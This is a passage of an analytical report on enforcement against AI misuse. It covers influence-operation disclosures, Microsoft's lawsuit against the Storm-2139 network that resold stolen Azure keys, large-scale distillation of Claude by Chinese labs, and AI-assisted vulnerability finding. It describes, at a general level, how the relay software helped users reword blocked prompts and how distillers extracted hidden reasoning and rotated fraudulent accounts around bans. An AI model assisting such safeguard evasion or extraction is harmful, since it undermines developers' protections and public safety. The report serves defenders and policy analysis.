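The more serious objection is that operators learn from published reports what to hide, and there is some evidence for this. Stop News had used unusually many AI-generated images, but when it returned in 2025 it asked ChatGPT for few of them. VIGINUM observed that the operation's use of such images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators seem to have read the coverage and adjusted. If others respond by moving their paperwork to an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI will lose its best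 source of information about them.

So far, many operators have not learned to keep their reports away from ChatGPT. In June 2025 OpenAI publicised the performance review that had helped it understand Sneer Review, and in February 2026 it described how status reports had exposed the campaign against Takaichi. Dark Clark's operators were still writing up their work in ChatGPT after the Bolivian hoax in May 2026. Linvill explained that they wanted to save effort, like anyone else who uses AI at work, and "in this case it helped get them caught". This evidence is biased, because operators who did learn to keep their reports away from ChatGPT would not appear in OpenAI's publications.

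Publication has probably done more than the bans in these cases, because the bans removed a tool that was easy to replace. OpenAI can limit what operators learn from its reports by choosing which details to publish. Publishing the name of a fake journalist or research centre helps editors and job applicants and gives the operators little. An explanation of how investigators connected one ChatGPT account to another is much more useful to the operators than to the public, so it is better shared privately with other companies.

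## Stolen and resold access: Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Some people misuse AI models through a paying customer's account without the customer's knowledge, and others sell them this access. Banning these accounts does little good because they don't belong to the people misusing them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network of such sellers and users, which it calls Storm-2139. It was the company's first legal case against people making harmful content with AI.

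### How a stolen key gets around a ban

Businesses usually connect their software to an AI model through an application programming interface, or API. Each request includes an API key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. Keys on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, consist of 52 random letters and numbers, so nobody could guess one, but anyone with a copy can use it. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish online, and thieves run automated searches for them.

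Suppose the hospital phishing group had stolen an API key from an accounting firm. To the AI developer, the group's requests would appear to come from an established customer with a valid payment card. Payment details that might have linked the group's own accounts would instead lead investigators to the accounting firm. Closing the account would cut off an innocent customer, and the group could switch to another stolen key.

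The better response is to revoke the key and issue a new one, but this achieves little if the thieves have many others. In July 2024 Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's AI incident response team, learned that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key but soon saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board, according to an account Microsoft published in May 2025. Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys in total, according to slides on the case published by the US National Conference of State Legislatures.

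A sudden change in a customer's behaviour is one good clue that its key has been stolen, such as when an accounting firm starts requesting pictures of film stars. According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company looks for suspicious patterns in each customer's requests and stores prompts for up to 30 days in case staff need to check them. But it lets some customers with confidential data turn this monitoring off, which would make a thief using one of their keys much harder to catch.

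### Toolmakers, resellers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into creators, who made the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users, who made the images.

The software had two main parts. One gave users a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model, so they needed no programming skill. The other ran on a relay server, which added a stolen key to each request and forwarded it to Azure, so the request seemed to come from the key's owner. The software also told users when a filter had blocked a prompt, which helped them find wording that got through.

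Microsoft alleges that six people in Iran, Austria, Britain, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United States built or ran this infrastructure. It also brought claims against seven users. Four had allegedly made abusive images, but the other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, did not appear to have broken any content rules. They may have just wanted cheap access. If so, some of the demand for stolen keys comes from people whose prompts would not trigger a classifier.

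The network is hard to stop at any single point because its members divide the work. If Microsoft blocks one user, the reseller still has other customers, and if it shuts down a reseller, users can look for another who runs the same software. At least two of the alleged resellers also offered models from several other companies, so replacing every stolen Azure key would not have put them out of business.

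### The lawsuit

Microsoft filed its complaint on 19 December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name. It filed under seal, which keeps a case secret at first, so the group had no warning and little chance to move its servers.

Microsoft's most direct legal ground was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids entering a computer without permission. A company can sue under this law if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, and Microsoft said its months of investigation had cost well over that. It also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted work. Microsoft argued that Azure's software is copyrighted and that its system of keys is such a lock. It had made a closely related copyright claim against TrickBot's operators.

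Microsoft also sued under two other federal laws, on trademarks and racketeering. The images carried a hidden label containing the Microsoft trademark, which probably explains the trademark claim. The racketeering law lets a company sue everyone in a criminal enterprise together, so it suits a network of toolmakers, resellers and users. Under Virginia law, Microsoft claimed that the defendants had interfered with its property and contracts.

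Microsoft sued in Virginia. The organisations that manage all .org and .net web addresses are both based there, and the group used one address of each kind. The group's relay also saved images to an Amazon computer in the state. These links allowed Microsoft to argue that a Virginia court had authority over the case even though most of the defendants lived abroad.

Going to court gave Microsoft powers that a developer does not get by banning an account. The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* explains that Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own server for analysis. The court also allowed expedited discovery, in which evidence is collected from other parties earlier than usual, and Microsoft had evidence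 preserved where the group hosted its infrastructure.

A judge also examined Microsoft's evidence before granting the order, which is more outside scrutiny than most threat reports get. But the judge heard only Microsoft's side, and no trial has tested the allegations.

### How the group reacted

The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Members of the group began guessing which of them Microsoft had sued, and some blamed each other. The next day, one of Microsoft's lawyers received an email about a member who was selling Azure access. The sender of another message claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but may have been a competitor with a reason to exaggerate. Members also published the lawyers' personal details and, in some cases, photographs, a kind of retaliation that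 companies rarely face when they quietly close an account.

On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who apparently lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The tips and the evidence that the court allowed it to collect had helped identify them. Naming them set off more arguments in the group and produced further evidence.

Microsoft presented the reaction as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The quarrels suggest that members were frightened and no longer trusted each other, but they are weak evidence that fewer people used stolen keys afterwards. Microsoft has not published counts from before and after the seizure, though it has reported a change in a similar case. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its major operations, it credits its action against Storm-1152, a seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, with cutting fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

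### The limits of going to court

Microsoft filed its complaint nearly five months after the stolen keys were discovered, and took another two months to name anyone. It revoked the group's access on discovery and strengthened its safeguards, according to *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* by Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. But the group had already generated thousands of harmful images, so the disruption came too late to prevent harm to the people pictured. A lawsuit is too slow to be the first response to misuse, and works better as a follow-up against people who keep coming back.

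Civil courts also can't arrest anyone. Microsoft dropped its claims against the alleged toolmaker in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. In May 2025 it said it was referring other people to police in the US and elsewhere. More than a year later, the Storm-2139 entry in Microsoft's list of operations still listed no arrest or judgment.

Referrals have led to punishment in some of Microsoft's other cases. Investigators' work with foreign partners led to arrests in Nigeria about three months after the company announced that it had seized web domains from RaccoonO365, a phishing service. Fifteen months after Microsoft acted against another phishing group, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two or three years in prison. These results depended on local authorities who were willing to act, and American investigators are unlikely to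 get similar help with a defendant in Iran.

If defendants abroad ignore the case, a court can still rule against them by default. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) did this in a suit Microsoft brought in 2019, and also granted a permanent injunction. Such rulings are mainly useful against infrastructure. In some cases a court monitor oversees the order for years so that Microsoft can quickly take down new servers. In a case against Chinese hackers that Microsoft began in December 2021, the monitor served until June 2025.

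The operators may still move somewhere the order doesn't reach. In May 2026, Microsoft seized infrastructure from Fox Tempest, which helped criminals disguise malware as verified software. In response, the group tried to move its operations and customers to another signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Storm-2139's customers could similarly have switched to another relay, especially since copies of the software may survive on other people's machines.

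Few AI developers could bring a case like this. Microsoft has been pursuing cybercriminals since 2008 and has its own investigators and lawyers for the purpose, whereas a small developer might struggle to pay for months of outside counsel. A small developer could share the expense by suing jointly with others, as Microsoft has done with industry groups in some cases. There is a good argument for sharing, because a relay that resells several companies' models harms all of them, and if only Microsoft sues, its competitors get some of the benefit without paying.

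### A stolen key as a hacking tool

Storm-2139's users mostly wanted images, but by 2026 criminals were also using stolen keys to break into other organisations. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several operators it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During their intrusions, they took victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to compromise a French retail chain and probe an online identity service. They also continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached.

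The key was probably for Claude, since Anthropic could describe what the attackers did with it. Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another intrusion went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

One operator had automated the search for new credentials. Ten rented cloud computers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and scanned the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left in it. The system sent verified credentials to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. Even a company that guarded its own systems well could lose a key through an app or a supplier.

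Providers can reduce the damage by detecting and revoking stolen keys sooner. If thieves steal ten keys a week and each one works for three weeks, they will have about 30 working keys at any time. If providers revoke each key within a day of its theft, the thieves will have only one or two.

Providers have some control over this. Microsoft advises customers to use a more secure login method for important software, or at least to replace their keys regularly. But in early 2025 keys were still the default for most Azure services. Changing that default would probably prevent more misuse than another lawsuit, though it would annoy customers who find keys convenient.

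### What a higher price can mean

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that prices for stolen AI access had more than doubled. The increase could be a sign of progress if working keys have become scarcer because providers revoke them faster and customers guard them better. It could also come from rising demand, which would mean that the problem is growing. The number of keys sold helps to tell these explanations apart.

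| What changed | Effect on price | Effect on number of keys sold | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers revoke stolen keys faster | Up | Down | Buyers complain that keys stop working |
| Customers leave fewer keys exposed | Up | Down | Automated searches find fewer keys |
| More people want access | Up | Up | More buyers and sellers enter the market |
| Each key buys more, such as a stronger model | Up | Up or down | Keys for older models rise less in price |

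Even when stolen keys really become scarcer, higher prices can raise resellers' income and give thieves more reason to look for keys. If a reseller used to sell 100 keys at $20 each and now sells 60 at $42, misuse through those keys may have fallen, but the reseller's income has risen from $2,000 to $2,520. Open-weight models limit how much prices can rise, because buyers can switch to one if it is good enough for the job.

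Growing demand seems the more likely main cause in 2026, although the evidence is thin. Microsoft seized Storm-2139's website more than a year and a half before Google reported the increase, and the booter market recovered from much larger seizures within weeks. Criminals had also become better at stealing credentials, as in the AI-assisted cloud intrusion described in the same Google report. More theft should push prices down, unless the stolen credentials rarely include AI keys or providers are revoking them much faster. Models had also become far more useful for hacking, and a stolen key lets an attacker use a model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Buyers who want many accounts so they can copy a model add to the demand for all kinds of access.

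AI developers have records that could settle the question. They could publish how many stolen keys they revoke each month and how long thieves had used each one. If both figures fell while prices rose, enforcement would be the more likely explanation.

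## Large-scale copying of models: the distillation campaigns

Some buyers of resold AI access want to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July for this purpose. Anthropic called it the largest such campaign it had measured.

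### How distillation works

A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then uses those answers to train another model, the student, to answer similarly. Companies often do this with their own models because a small student can keep some of a large teacher's skills and is cheaper to run.

A useful set of answers can be small. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

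Answers are more useful for training a student model if they include the teacher's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a student trained on this reasoning can learn the method as well as the result. Google and Anthropic usually show users only a summary of the reasoning, so distillers try to extract the full text. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to target Gemini's reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time.

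### Misuse or a breach of contract?

OpenAI and Anthropic both place restrictions on using their models' outputs to train competing models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale.

The complaint is partly commercial, since the copier gains capabilities without paying for the research behind them. It is also about security, because the student model may learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gave no measurements.

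The original developer also can't monitor how people use the copy, and nobody can if the copier releases it as an open-weight model. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that attackers of all kinds could then use the model without worrying about safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The ARTEX operator gave up on Claude and switched to more permissive Chinese models, which shows that attackers value such alternatives, but the case doesn't show that those models were produced by distillation.

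The opposing view is that this is mainly a dispute about terms of service, since distillation is not illegal in itself. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers openly described using OpenAI's GPT-4 to help train Qwen models, which suggests that they didn't regard it as theft. Ownership is also contested, as Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, because American developers trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

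Google's account supports part of this view. Google treats distillation as intellectual property theft, but says the risk falls mostly on developers, not ordinary users. It had also seen distillation attempts by companies and researchers worldwide.

These are good reasons not to treat all distillation as an attack, but they do much less to justify opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, which is fraud whatever the purpose.

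Some of the campaigns also exposed other people's data. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days, then presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. One customer, probably affiliated with China's military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. That customer had no reason to expect an American company to receive the request.

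### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Alibaba's operators mainly wanted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They added the same instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, and converted the replies into training data. They concentrated on software engineering and long tasks in which a model uses tools. Anthropic says the data went into three versions of Qwen, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

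At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over the three months, so the activity was sustained.

In its September report, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

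| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

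In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Alibaba's total is over nine times as large, but it doesn't show the growth of one campaign because Alibaba was not among those three companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which appear in both disclosures, offer a fairer comparison. Together they made over 35 million exchanges in the summer, more than double the February total for all three companies.

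Bans had not ended the copying. But as with the 832 banned accounts, some of the apparent growth may come from better detection, because Anthropic strengthened its classifiers during the year. The two disclosures may also cover periods of different lengths.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions, but did not explain how it linked the accounts to Alibaba or traced the answers into Qwen. US agencies have also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude earlier, in late 2025. Their finding makes the later campaign more plausible but doesn't confirm its size.

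The disruption came too late to prevent the copying, because a ban can't retrieve answers that someone has already saved. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Even if bans had halved the traffic, Alibaba might have kept most of the benefit.

### Why new accounts replace banned ones

A single distillation request can look as harmless as one step of a decomposition attack, so investigators look for patterns across accounts, such as sudden jumps in usage, repetitive prompts and unusually heavy use for the price of the subscription. Anthropic also has classifiers to detect extraction. An instruction that recurs in millions of requests is presumably easy to find once someone has noticed it, but volume alone is weak evidence of distillation because large business customers also send huge numbers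 of similar requests.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. Waiting until it has done so is less risky with distillers, who only collect more of the model's answers in the meantime, than it would have been with the GTG-1002 spies, who could have broken into more companies.

Even when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts at once, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Such accounts come from proxy services, known as transfer stations, which open them in bulk and also use stolen API keys. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the services have reason to replace banned accounts even if one customer leaves.

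Faster bans would raise the operators' expenses. At 860 exchanges per account per day, they need about 3,500 working accounts to reach 3 million exchanges a day. They must add 350 new accounts a day if each lasts ten days, or 3,500 if each lasts only one. That would be a serious burden for a small scam, but a large company that hopes to save much of the cost of developing a leading model could probably afford it.

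Some labs can avoid opening accounts. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Banning a lab's accounts would not stop it from buying transcripts already for sale. MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of the service's customers.

### Making the answers harder to copy

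Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful to distillers. It summarises Claude's reasoning and has restricted the editing of earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had used to reveal that reasoning. It can require suspicious users to verify their identity and ban those who fail.

Distillers look for ways around these measures. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

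Zhipu had less success distilling the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other generally available models, and eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

Some outside evidence suggests that such measures slow competitors. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous person's account, and Zhipu released a different model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

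### The US advisory

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July it accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign describes requests sent mostly to Opus and does not mention Fable.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

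The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also found that when a provider blocked one route, operators switched to another automatically. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction.

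None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the Commerce Ministry said they had no factual or legal basis.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is the hardest to test. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed. A good test would compare similar models trained with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could easily run it.

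The agencies recommended better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies. They also suggested that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, without telling them, to make the copied data less useful. Google already has defences that can make a student model perform worse.

The Next Web objects that this could harm innocent customers, since anyone the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A customer who loses an account by mistake can at least complain, which also helps the developer learn how often it makes such mistakes. The benefit may not last, since the agencies found that distillers were already checking whether providers had altered their models' behaviour.

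### Sanctions, chip rules and bills

After the April memo, Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. Penalties have been slow to arrive. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, but the government held off to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

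The main measures that followed were about chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced US chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese-owned companies large amounts of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Four days later the Commerce Department put Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, on the Entity List. The department cited a risk of chip diversion but gave no details of any violation by Apex, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

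The chip rule could limit what companies gain from distillation, because training a student model on copied answers takes computing power. But it could also encourage distillation, because scarce chips make ready-made answers more valuable. The rule will also make it harder to judge Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, because the source who blamed those safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay expected the new restrictions to delay the model further.

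Congress was still considering bills on distillation in the autumn. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three other bills to the annual defence package, but those concerned chips and chipmaking equipment (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

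The threat of penalties may already have had some effect. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs.

### How competing developers share information

Zhipu's campaign illustrates why competitors need to share what they find. Zhipu distilled another American company's model and used Claude to grade the answers, so Anthropic could see part of an attack on a competitor. In its account of the case, Anthropic doesn't say whether it warned that company.

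The Frontier Model Forum has a channel for such warnings. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities particular to the most advanced models. They might warn each other about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, for example, or a network of fraudulent accounts. xAI is not a member, although the agencies listed its model Grok among DeepSeek's targets.

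Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. Telling another developer about a stolen payment card is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but an agreement by six companies to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, especially when that customer competes with them, as a distilling lab does. Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public.

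Privacy also limits what evidence developers can share. Xiaomi's requests to Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its own users. Sending those transcripts to another developer as evidence would spread the data further. Network addresses or the wording of a repeated instruction would reveal much less about those users and might be enough for the other developer to find the same campaign in its own records.

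Meserole gave no examples or figures for how often members use the Forum's channel. Direct sharing between companies is better documented. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages. Other companies' models made profile pictures and suggested replies for real people whom the studio paid to make the apps seem genuine. Anthropic banned the accounts and told those companies how the studio was using their models. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided detection in their stores. Anthropic did not report what any of these companies did next, so it is unclear whether the studio lost access to models other than Claude.

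## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Account bans, lawsuits and defences against distillation are meant to limit attackers' access to AI. Fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them works even against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. AI developers increasingly use their own models to look for such flaws, and some hold back their most capable models while software makers repair the flaws the models find.

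A flaw with no fix yet is called a zero-day. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, but it stays dangerous on every machine without the fix. Defenders therefore have to find the flaw before attackers do, then get the fix onto people's machines in time.

### Two attacks that Google tried to pre-empt

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws. In 2025, Google's threat analysts found signs that hackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. They gave the few clues they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, whose developers released a fix in late June. Google announced the case on 15 July.

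In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company had predicted the attack and "cut it off beforehand". Google Cloud added that the attackers knew about the flaw and "had every intention of using" it.

The public evidence confirms that the flaw existed and that SQLite fixed it, but not that anyone was about to exploit it. Google would not name the hackers or describe the clues. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* says that the company also refused to share technical details, and that there appear to be no reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in a real attack. Such reports would be absent whether Google prevented an attack or no attack was imminent.

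The official entry for the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), makes more modest claims than Google's announcements. It credits a Google analyst, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The announcements called the flaw critical, but in the entry Google rated it 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high, and described an attack as difficult to carry out.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the second case on 11 May 2026. Prominent cybercriminals were planning a mass attack through a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool. Their exploit, a short program that used the flaw, let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and worked with the maker to disrupt the plan.

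Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think they used Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. The flaw was also of a kind that these models are good at finding. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rules, and conventional testing software tends to miss such logic errors because it mostly looks for crashes.

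This time Google claimed only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* used the same wording. The caution is justified, because Google can't see every computer that runs the tool, and the criminals may have tried the exploit on a few targets beforehand. Google did not name the tool, so its users can't search their own records for earlier attacks. It also did not say when it found the exploit, so the response time is unknown.

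If Google's accounts are right, both cases were pre-emption. The May case also shows the main advantage of fixing flaws. Google had no Gemini account to ban, but it could still remove the weakness the whole plan depended on.

Defenders often learn about a flaw long after attackers start using it. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a zero-day in VMware vCenter since at least early September 2026. Broadcom, which makes the software, released a fix more than two months later.

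### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Google started from clues about particular attackers. Anthropic began a much broader search, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic said at the time that no company had safeguards good enough for a broad release of such a model.

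Twelve companies took part in Project Glasswing at first, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists eleven partners, all American: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations.

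Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

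Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public dashboard of the results. The May figures in the table come from Techzine and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

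| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,866 |
| Publicly fixed | 97 | 217 |

Between May and November, the number of fixes a little more than doubled, while the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix more than tripled. Maintainers had fixed 217 flaws, about 4% of the 5,276 that reviewers had confirmed as real and distinct. The fixes amount to 0.6% of all the candidates, but that figure understates the project's results because nobody has checked most of the candidates, and many may be duplicates or mistakes.

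### Why so few fixes

A model can scan a project quickly, but people still have to confirm that each flaw is real, report it privately, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. The open-source maintainers who receive the reports are often volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

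Anthropic responded to the backlog by passing more of the checking to maintainers. It released a scanner that lets them search their own projects and sort the results, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. This helps well-staffed projects, but for others it may only move the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

The quality of the reports therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence on it is mixed. As of May, outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the more serious findings and confirmed 90.6%. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as real but of low severity. cURL may be an unusually hard case, because people have examined its code for decades and fewer real flaws probably remain for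 a model to find.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the most persistent critic of Glasswing's results. He found that between September and November Anthropic added 4,613 findings to its public ledger of flaws, while only 15 were newly marked as fixed. He also questioned how Anthropic could claim that 94.2% of its findings were real when the ledger contained so many duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic may count duplicates as real, though a second report of the same flaw doesn't help a maintainer. Withdrawn entries make up 5.7% of the ledger, so excluding only those would leave 94.3%, almost exactly the figure Anthropic claimed.

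In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. He also rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them until a fix is widely used.

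The 217 fixes also undercount what the project has achieved. They cover open-source projects, not the partners' own products, and Mozilla fixed more flaws than that, 271, in one version of Firefox. Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic had not updated its ledger from May until September, so it may be missing recent fixes. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product based on a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. The bottleneck seems worst where maintainers lack both the staff and the money to keep up.

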